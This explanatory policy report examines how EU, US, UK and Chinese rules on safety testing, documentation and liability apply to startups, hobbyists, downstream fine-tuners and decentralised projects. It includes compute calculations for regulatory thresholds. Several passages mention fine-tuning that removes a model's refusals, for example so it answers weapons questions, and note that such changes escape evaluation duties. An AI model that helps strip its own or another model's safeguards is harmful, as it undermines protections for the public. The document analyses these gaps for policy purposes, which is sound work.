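# Safety standards, testing and liability for AI built outside the large laboratories

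## Who builds AI outside the large laboratories

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Many more people build AI with far less staff, money and computing power. They include startups, university groups, hobbyists who modify published models, volunteer networks, and software firms whose products run on others' models. The term "small developer" covers all of them only loosely, since it can mean a company valued at a billion dollars or a student with a gaming computer. Legislators wrote most recent AI safety law with the large laboratories in mind. It is far less settled what everyone else should have to do before releasing a model, and who should pay if the model causes harm.

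Hugging Face, the best-known platform for storing and downloading AI models, held 2.96 million public models at the end of July 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of the platform's summer survey. Of these models, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of the repositories drew 99.2% of all downloads. A rule that applied to every published model would therefore mainly affect models that few people use. Some of the popular models, however, come from outside large companies. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

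### Weights, fine-tuning and compute

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that runs them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over billions or trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A model is "open-weight" if anyone may download its weights, but "open source" requires more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

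Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A few thousand examples can teach a general model to draft legal letters, or to comply with requests it used to refuse. The organisation that trained the original model is the upstream developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for any actor, from an individual to a large corporation, that modifies another actor's model.

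Laws often sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training. A standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes four more.

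Take Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the American startup Arcee AI. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give it 400 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a small part of the network for any one token. Only the 13 billion active parameters count. With 17 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

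That is above the 10²³ at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, and about an eighth of the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes systemic risk. The estimate is rough and leaves out Arcee's first few training runs, which became unstable, and the computing a partner company used to generate more than 8 trillion tokens of artificial training text.

The same formula gives tiny figures for fine-tuning. Training Trinity Large on a further 100 million tokens would add less than a hundred-thousandth to its total training compute. The compute a downstream developer uses is therefore a poor guide to what the resulting model can do, because nearly all of its ability comes from the downloaded model. That model may be very capable, since Mozilla puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones.

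### Five kinds of small developer

Arcee, a startup founded in 2023, used to adapt other developers' models and now trains its own. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had 30 million dollars in the bank when it decided to build from scratch, and that its whole 2025 range of models cost about 20 million dollars, including salaries. In September 2026 investors valued it at more than a billion dollars. Even a developer that owns its model outright relies on other companies that a regulator could find. In Arcee's case, one supplier managed the cluster of 2,048 specialised chips on which it trained Trinity Large, and another prepared the data.

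Downstream developers are far more numerous. In a survey quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight family, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Unsloth, one of the busiest of these developers, is a community account that publishes versions of well-known models, either compressed to run on cheaper machines or prepared for fine-tuning. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Unsloth's version of a Qwen model is two steps removed from Alibaba and may never have dealt with Alibaba or Unsloth.

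University and non-profit laboratories publish their models and deliberately give up control of them, because models that outsiders cannot open are of little use to other scientists. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, makes the Olmo family of language models. On 30 November 2026, it announced a week of releases meant to give researchers the entire stack behind its AI, from model training to research agents. A Swiss public consortium has done something similar with a national model that it trained on public supercomputers.

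Decentralised projects train models without a data centre. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 machines, mostly consumer graphics cards on home internet connections, trained a model called Pluralis-8B over 40 days. The software split the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so no participant ever held the full weights. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during training. The run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used to train Trinity Large. Covenant-72B, a larger decentralised project, used roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

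Such projects lack an owner to varying degrees. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) reserve "decentralised" for training on computers that a community provides, with no central coordinator, and they observed that no training protocol had fully met this definition. Pluralis-8B did not fully meet it either, because a single service admitted participants and checked their software, and Pluralis, the company behind the run, hosted the services that saved and monitored its progress.

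The last group builds applications and agents on other people's models without changing the weights. OpenCode, a coding agent that Arcee used in preparing its training data, lets a separately supplied language model edit files, run tests, read the errors and try again. Williams and colleagues count such scaffolding as a modification too, because it can make a model considerably more capable, but they exclude businesses that use a model as supplied. Nobody has a good count of the group. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a figure of over 5 million AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020, but many of those will be exercises or abandoned experiments.

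### What a large laboratory does before and after release

A large laboratory runs safety evaluations before it releases a model. Some measure ability, such as whether the model could find and exploit a software flaw or help a novice make a pathogen. Others measure behaviour, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests even when a tester tries to trick it. The laboratory may also give early access to outside testers, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute. Managers then decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

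The laboratory controls access to the model by keeping the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the laboratory decides who gets an account and which functions they may use. It monitors the traffic, usually with automated filters that flag suspicious requests for staff to review. When something goes wrong, it can tighten a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. Because every customer uses the same copy, a repair reaches them all at once.

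This is among the better practices, and not every large company follows it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when an advanced model is fit for open release. It also notes that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework.

A small team can usually run ordinary evaluations. Sirovatka and colleagues report Trinity Large's speed and its scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but no tests for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour. Arcee may have run some privately, so this is weak evidence about what the company did, though it does suggest what a well-funded startup regards as part of a release. Sirovatka and colleagues explain that they used most of their computing time for the main training run and kept the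 later stage, in which developers normally shape a model's behaviour, "relatively light".

Small teams tend to lack specialists who can judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous, contacts at an outside testing body, and staff on duty to watch for misuse and respond. Williams and colleagues argue that downstream developers may also know too little about the original model to tell how their own changes affected it, while the upstream developer cannot foresee every change that others will make. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards and standard evaluations often failed to detect it. Application builders are better placed when the model they use runs on the upstream developer's servers, because that developer's access rules and monitoring still apply.

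Once a developer publishes a model's weights, whether the developer is Meta or a student, it can no longer control access to the model or monitor its use, because the copies run on machines it cannot see. A licence can forbid misuse but is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence terms prohibited this. The developer also cannot recall the model. It can issue a warning, publish a corrected version or ask a hosting platform to take the old one down, but people who have already downloaded the model can ignore all of this. Evaluation and outside testing are still possible and become easier, since anyone can run the tests. But the results come too late to affect who has the model, so safety depends almost entirely on what the developer checked before release.

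Kryś and colleagues argue that the owners of data centres remain a point of control even after a large model's weights are public, because running the model for many users takes specialised chips that mostly sit in data centres. They are right about the biggest models, but data centres offer much less control over small ones. 华尔街见闻 reported that, among the Hugging Face models whose size is known, those under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads. That figure doesn't show whether models of that size can do serious harm.

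### Standards, duties and liability

Suppose a two-person company fine-tunes an open-weight model to advise patients on doses of medicine. Society has three instruments for making that product safe.

The mildest measure is a technical standard, a document in which experts set out how to test a model and what result is good enough. A standard is not binding on its own, and companies follow one because a customer insists or a law refers to it. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is similar voluntary guidance.

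A legal duty can instead apply before harm occurs. A statute could require the company to test the model before offering it to patients, and a regulator could then fine the company for skipping the test even if every dose the model recommended had been correct. The duties that Williams and colleagues consider for downstream developers include testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

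Liability does not require anyone to inspect anything in advance. A patient who takes a wrong dose can sue, and a court decides whether the company must pay. Under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, that often depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

The instruments interact: a court may use the technical standard to decide what counts as reasonable care, and a statute may provide that following the standard is enough. They also fail for different reasons. A duty has little effect if the regulator cannot find the developer, and liability has little effect if the company has no money or nobody can prove which model did the damage.

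Small teams have particular reason to distinguish safety standards from quality control, which people often confuse. A safety standard sets the level of safety a product must meet. It might require a dosing model to give no dangerous answers to a thousand test questions. Quality control is the routine that keeps the product at that level. The company repeats the test after every change, records which version each customer has, logs complaints and corrects faults. A quality management system is this routine written down as procedures. The routine may only keep an unsafe product consistent if the team has no standard to test against. But a team that skips the routine can pass the test in March, fine-tune the model again in April and ship something worse without noticing.

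### Four views

People disagree about which of these instruments to use and whom to apply them to. Some would regulate only the largest developers, because they think the most capable models pose the most serious dangers and that heavy duties would overwhelm small teams while adding little safety. Others want equal duties wherever the danger is equal, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous when a small team builds it. A third group would place the duties on the companies that small developers depend on, such as upstream developers, cloud providers and hosting platforms, which are few enough to supervise and have enough money to comply. Advocates of liability and insurance would set few rules in advance and make whoever causes harm pay for it, relying on insurers to ensure that the money is available.

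## What European law already requires

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies to developers anywhere in the world who supply AI in the EU. It has separate rules for models and for systems, which are products that run on a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The duties for models grow with training compute and do not apply to most small developers. The duties for systems depend on the product's purpose, and a two-person company has nearly the same ones as a multinational.

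Most of these duties fall on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the model or system is free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository places it on the market, and the developer who uploads it is the provider, not the hosting platform. The Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a student who publishes a model purely as a hobby may fall outside it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

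### Three steps for models

| Training compute | Status | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ FLOP | Normally not a general-purpose AI model | Nothing specific to models |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | General-purpose AI model | Keep technical documentation for regulators; inform developers who build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data; appoint a representative in the EU if based elsewhere |
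| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed to be a model with systemic risk | All of the above; notify the Commission; evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and the machines that hold it |

The lower threshold comes from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. To turn this into a compute figure, the European Commission looked at eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and estimated that their training took from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It left out several models by academic groups and research non-profits because it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

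Whether a model is above the 10²³ FLOP line depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. The smallest of the eight models, with 600 million parameters, is above the line because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while the largest is below it. Pluralis-8B, which volunteers trained on home connections, is also below the line, and Covenant-72B and Trinity Large are above it. To count as general-purpose, a model must also be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows exceptions to these criteria. It excludes a model that only transcribes speech, even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and includes an unusually versatile model below 10²³ FLOP.

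The duties at the middle step are mostly about disclosure. The technical documentation covers the model's design, training, data, computing and energy use, and the provider must give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. The provider must also give developers who build on the model a description of its abilities and limits, without being asked. Its copyright policy must include a way to detect and respect rights holders' notices refusing the use of their work for training. At this step, the provider must record the evaluations it ran but does not have to look for dangerous abilities, so a startup that tested only mathematics and coding could comply.

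Safety testing becomes mandatory at the upper threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. This can happen before training starts, since developers reserve computing in advance. The provider may argue that its model is still less capable than the most advanced ones, but not that its safeguards take the model out of the category, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to meet the duties. The Commission can also place a model in this category even if it is below the threshold, when its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, so a small developer with an exceptionally good model can't be sure that low compute will exempt it.

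The count towards the 10²⁵ threshold includes the compute used to generate synthetic training text, unless that text is publicly accessible. Arcee's Trinity Large was trained on 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the model that generated the text would have needed more than 500 billion active parameters to bring the total to 10²⁵, so Trinity Large is probably below the threshold. In distillation, where a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, the provider need not count the compute used to train the stronger model. A small team can therefore acquire some of a leading model's ability while keeping its own compute low.

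Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed measures. The Commission then mainly checks whether they keep to it. A provider that doesn't sign has to explain its own approach, for instance by comparing it with each measure in the Code, and can expect more requests for information. For a small team at the middle step, signing is probably less work.

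The Code's section on systemic risk is written for a larger organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment that requires providers to allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. Providers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A team of five could divide the roles among themselves, but they would have trouble checking one another's work independently.

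The duties for models have applied since August 2025, though providers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

### The open-source exemption

A provider that publishes its model openly is exempt from some of the middle step's duties if it meets three conditions. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its limitations. The provider may not charge for the model, directly or indirectly.

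The European Commission reads these conditions fairly strictly. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. A licence may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. A provider loses the exemption if people must buy support to use the model, or if they can get it only from the provider's own website and have to look at advertisements there. Optional paid services, the usual business of an open-source startup, are allowed, even a premium version with extra features.

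The exemption removes both documentation duties and, for a provider outside the EU, the duty to appoint a representative there. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. This is because anyone with the weights, architecture and instructions already has much of what the documentation would contain, but can't tell from them what the model was trained on. Mozilla found gaps in open releases, which suggests that the Commission is right about this. If Trinity Large meets the conditions, Arcee's only duties to the EU as its provider are the copyright policy and the summary.

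The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because publishing a model can replace a document that describes it but doesn't make a dangerous model any safer. A provider may also find it harder to take the measures needed to comply once it has released a model openly, according to Recital 112 of the Act.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission has decided that a developer who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider, with all the duties that follow, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

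Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the formula from the previous section, the original training took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the whole model on a billion tokens, which is a lot for a small team, takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or 5,000 times less than the line. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, only the tokens matter, and the downstream developer would need 5 trillion of them to become a provider.

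If the original developer hasn't disclosed its compute and nobody can reasonably estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. In the example, that would lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²², still some 80 times what the fine-tuning used. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now reach the threshold and says it is mainly meant for the future. A developer who reaches it has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original was a model with systemic risk, however, the modified one is too, and its new provider takes on the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

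A harmful change may need very little compute. Suppose someone uses the billion tokens to train the model to answer questions about weapons that it used to refuse. That person isn't a provider. The original developer had no duty to evaluate the model for such dangers either, since 6.3 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold for systemic risk. So the Act's rules for models don't require anyone to evaluate its safety before or after the change.

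The law offers more protection when the original model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, because its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life. One of the European Commission's reasons for the one-third rule is that an original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications. That implies the provider should anticipate at least some smaller modifications, such as the removal of refusals.

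Because compute is only an indicator, the European Commission could in theory treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, but its published answers to common questions give little reason to expect this. They say that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third compute threshold. Even if the Commission made an exception, the new provider of a model without systemic risk would have to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary, but not a safety test. The guidelines also provide no method for adding up successive modifications by different people, although much of the work on open-weight models happens this way. Nor does the threshold cover scaffolding, which can make a model more capable without any training.

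### High-risk systems

The two-person company whose fine-tuned model advises patients on medicine doses has extensive obligations under the rules for AI systems, but none under the rules for AI models.

The Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and identifying people remotely by their faces. The second is when the system is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The dosing adviser would probably belong here, as medical software. Small companies and open-source systems are not exempt in either case.

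The provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable harms, reduce them, and test the product against measures chosen in advance, and must keep this risk management process running for as long as the product is in use. For the dosing company, that might mean deciding what rate of dangerous answers is tolerable, testing the product against that rate, and testing again after each change to the model. The company must also check that its data are suitable, design the product so that a person can oversee it, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. It must have a quality management system that sets out who does all this and how, and technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the product complies. After release, it must monitor the product and report serious incidents.

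A product must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements, before it is sold. For most uses on the list, the provider carries out the check itself and signs a declaration. An outside body must check face recognition and other biometric systems unless the provider has followed official standards in full. Products such as medical software follow the procedure in their own sector's law, so the dosing company would probably need an outside body to check its product.

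A provider whose product falls in a listed area may conclude that the product poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task. The provider must then write down its reasons before release and register the product in an EU database. This exemption is useful for small firms, but it depends on their own judgement of their product.

Small providers also need information that only the upstream developer has. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, tightened the Act's rules on sharing it. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will provide, and authorities can now fine companies that fail to do so. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models.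 Taken literally, the rule would require Alibaba to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on a downloaded Qwen model. It is hard to see how that would work when the supplier doesn't know who its users are.

### Later dates and missing standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the two compute thresholds or the duties of model providers.

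Products already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Once one copy has been lawfully sold, later copies of the same product are exempt too. A company that sells recruitment software in 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to comply. If the software is intended for use by public authorities, however, the deadline is August 2030. The exemption is convenient for small firms, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements.

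The main reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Without these standards, a small provider must work out for itself what "accurate enough" means for its product, and may find out that it was wrong only from a regulator.

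The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard was published in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on a Spanish engineering site, identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. So a provider now has an official standard for quality management but none yet for safety, and the dosing company still has no standard that sets a limit on wrong doses.

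By October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers providers to the Code of Practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption as standards would. The way the standards bodies work has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, calls for more openness. This matters particularly to small developers, because few of them can spare someone to sit on a standards committee for years.

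### Relief for small firms

EU law defines a small or medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most 50 million euros or a balance sheet of at most 43 million. The Act already gave these firms concessions, and the Omnibus extended several of them to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most 150 million euros or a balance sheet of at most 129 million.

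Both groups may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which outside examiners must accept. Small and medium-sized firms may also simplify parts of their quality management system, which only companies with fewer than ten staff could do before. This option is not open to a firm with close ownership ties to another business, which generally means that one owns a quarter or more of the other, so a startup with a large corporate investor might not qualify. How much work the option saves will depend on the Commission's guidelines, since the level of protection has to stay the same.

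Firms can try out a product in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises development and testing before release. Each member state must have one running by August 2027, a year later than first planned. Entry is normally free for small and medium-sized firms, and smaller firms will have priority in any sandbox that the AI Office opens. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith will not be fined under the Act, but people it injures can still bring claims against it.

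Small firms also face lower maximum fines. The limit for breaking most high-risk duties is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A startup with a turnover of 2 million euros therefore risks at most 60,000 euros. The Omnibus gave mid-caps the same protection, except for fines over banned uses. The lower limit doesn't apply to the separate fines for providers of general-purpose models, so the same startup could be fined up to 15 million euros for publishing such a model without a training-data summary. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would surely impose much less, but the difference is odd in a law that is otherwise more lenient towards small firms.

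Opinions differ on the value of these changes. ACT, a trade group whose members had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies, welcomes the changes in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) as an answer to several of their concerns. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers them "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time. Raposo has the better case on the substance of the high-risk duties, because a small provider gets shorter forms and a later start but must still manage risks, test its product and pass a conformity assessment. These duties also protect the public, so whether keeping them was a missed opportunity depends on how much they cost and how much harm they prevent.

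### What already applies at any size

Until December 2027, the Act's main rules for small application developers are its bans and transparency duties. Anyone who offers a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This duty began on 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August 2026.

A new ban that started the same day covers systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to systems built for that purpose. It also applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that a user can obtain without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Those steps can include removing certain material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering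 its output and acting on reports of misuse.

For this one kind of harm, a hobbyist's image generator may need protection comparable to a large company's, at least if the hobbyist supplies it commercially. It is less clear how the ban applies to open-weight models. The ban concerns systems, and under the Act's recitals a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. A file of weights may therefore fall outside the ban, although the recitals to the Omnibus mention open-source releases when they discuss how providers should respond to misuse. The Omnibus also does not define a "significant" technical modification. If a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, a court may have to decide whether the person who published the model should have expected that.

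## What the United States, Britain and China already require

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. California, New York and Illinois have each passed an AI safety law for developers of the most capable models, but these laws cover almost no small developers. Consumer protection, medical-device and criminal law apply to developers of any size. Britain relies mostly on general laws like these, while China regulates AI services offered to the public, regardless of the size of the company that runs them.

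### Three state laws

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

All three laws are about catastrophic risk. California defines this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does this by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or by escaping control.

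| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Annual revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" | More than 500 million dollars | More than 500 million dollars | More than 500 million dollars |
| Duties above the compute threshold, whatever the revenue | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers |
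| Further duties above both thresholds | Publish and follow a safety framework; report to the state on risks from the company's own use of its models | Publish and follow a safety framework; file ownership and business details with the state | Publish and follow a safety framework; file ownership and business details with the state; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars for a first violation, 3 million for later ones | 3 million dollars for later violations |
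| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

In a safety framework, a company explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it will do then, and how it protects the weights from theft. The company sets these standards itself, and the state can fine it for breaking them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that Illinois's auditors will also check compliance with the company's own framework. New York dropped a similar audit clause after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry.

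According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they know the technology best, but makes them disclose enough for the government to check. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says he thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. This approach gives small developers free examples of other companies' frameworks, but no official measure of what is safe enough.

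### Between the two thresholds

Suppose a startup trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earns 40 million dollars a year. It is a "frontier developer" but not a large one, and under SB 53 it has four duties:

- It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model or a substantially modified version. The report gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use.
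- It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.
- It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.
- It may not silence or punish employees who work on safety for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act, and it must tell them about these rights.

The startup doesn't need a safety framework, an assessment of catastrophic risk or an outside tester. It can release the model without testing for dangerous abilities, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about the danger. European law is much stricter, since 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is twenty times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and requires safety testing.

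Even these four duties are weakly enforced. The section on fines in California's Act names only large frontier developers, so the startup would not be fined under it for failing to publish its report. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

Incident reporting is also less useful when the weights are public. The deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that most types of incident under the state laws require actual harm. A discovery that a model could help someone make a weapon would therefore not normally count.

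Few developers are in this position, because training above the threshold is expensive. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds

or about 70 million hours. At two dollars an hour, that comes to roughly 140 million dollars, though newer chips can bring the cost down. Arcee's Trinity Large used about a seventy-fifth of the compute needed to reach the threshold, and the volunteer-trained Covenant-72B about a two-hundredth. For now the category mainly matters to startups with rich investors and few customers.

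### Fine-tuning a model above the threshold

There are many more downstream developers, so it matters whether the state laws could apply to someone who fine-tunes a very large model. A student might, for example, download an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tune it with another 10²⁰ FLOP.

California counts the compute for the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, so the student's version is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The student has used a millionth of that amount, so on the natural reading the student is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the Act.

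A regulator could argue instead that the upstream developer's compute counts towards the student's total, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the compute threshold, and the rule for that threshold includes the original training run. On that reading, a hobbyist who made a trivial change to a very large model would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, which seems an unlikely aim for a law about the largest developers. Even so, the hobbyist would not need a framework and would still be exempt from the fines.

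The natural reading also leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it further. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer because neither passed the threshold alone. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover. The other two states face much the same problem because their laws closely follow California's.

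A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball is clearer, providing that anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the fine-tuned version. This definition would include a great many hobbyists unless other thresholds excluded them.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, set compute and cost thresholds instead. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than 100 million dollars to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than 10 million dollars. Fine-tuning that fell short of either threshold produced a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill thus protected people who made smaller modifications by making the original developer responsible for changes it might never hear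 about, which was a particular problem for developers who published weights.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Critics had objected that its thresholds could go out of date, and later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 omits SB 1047's 10-million-dollar threshold and its rule on derivatives. Under the natural reading of SB 53's definitions, a small modifier still has no duties, but the upstream developer also has no express duty to prevent harm from modified versions, as it would have had under SB 1047.

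### Federal commitments and reviews

The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements with the largest companies. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's AI task force gave them until 31 December 2026 to hire the auditors. These commitments place no duties on small developers. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the commitments as a step towards self-regulation but says they leave other questions about frontier AI open.

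An executive order of June 2026 also set up a voluntary review, in which certain frontier developers share models with the government before release so that officials can assess threats to national security and cybersecurity. The review can delay a product. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad release in July.

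The review apparently leaves out open-weight models, though its exact scope is uncertain because little about the programme is public. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the omission partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association, which were defending open models against possible restrictions on Chinese ones.

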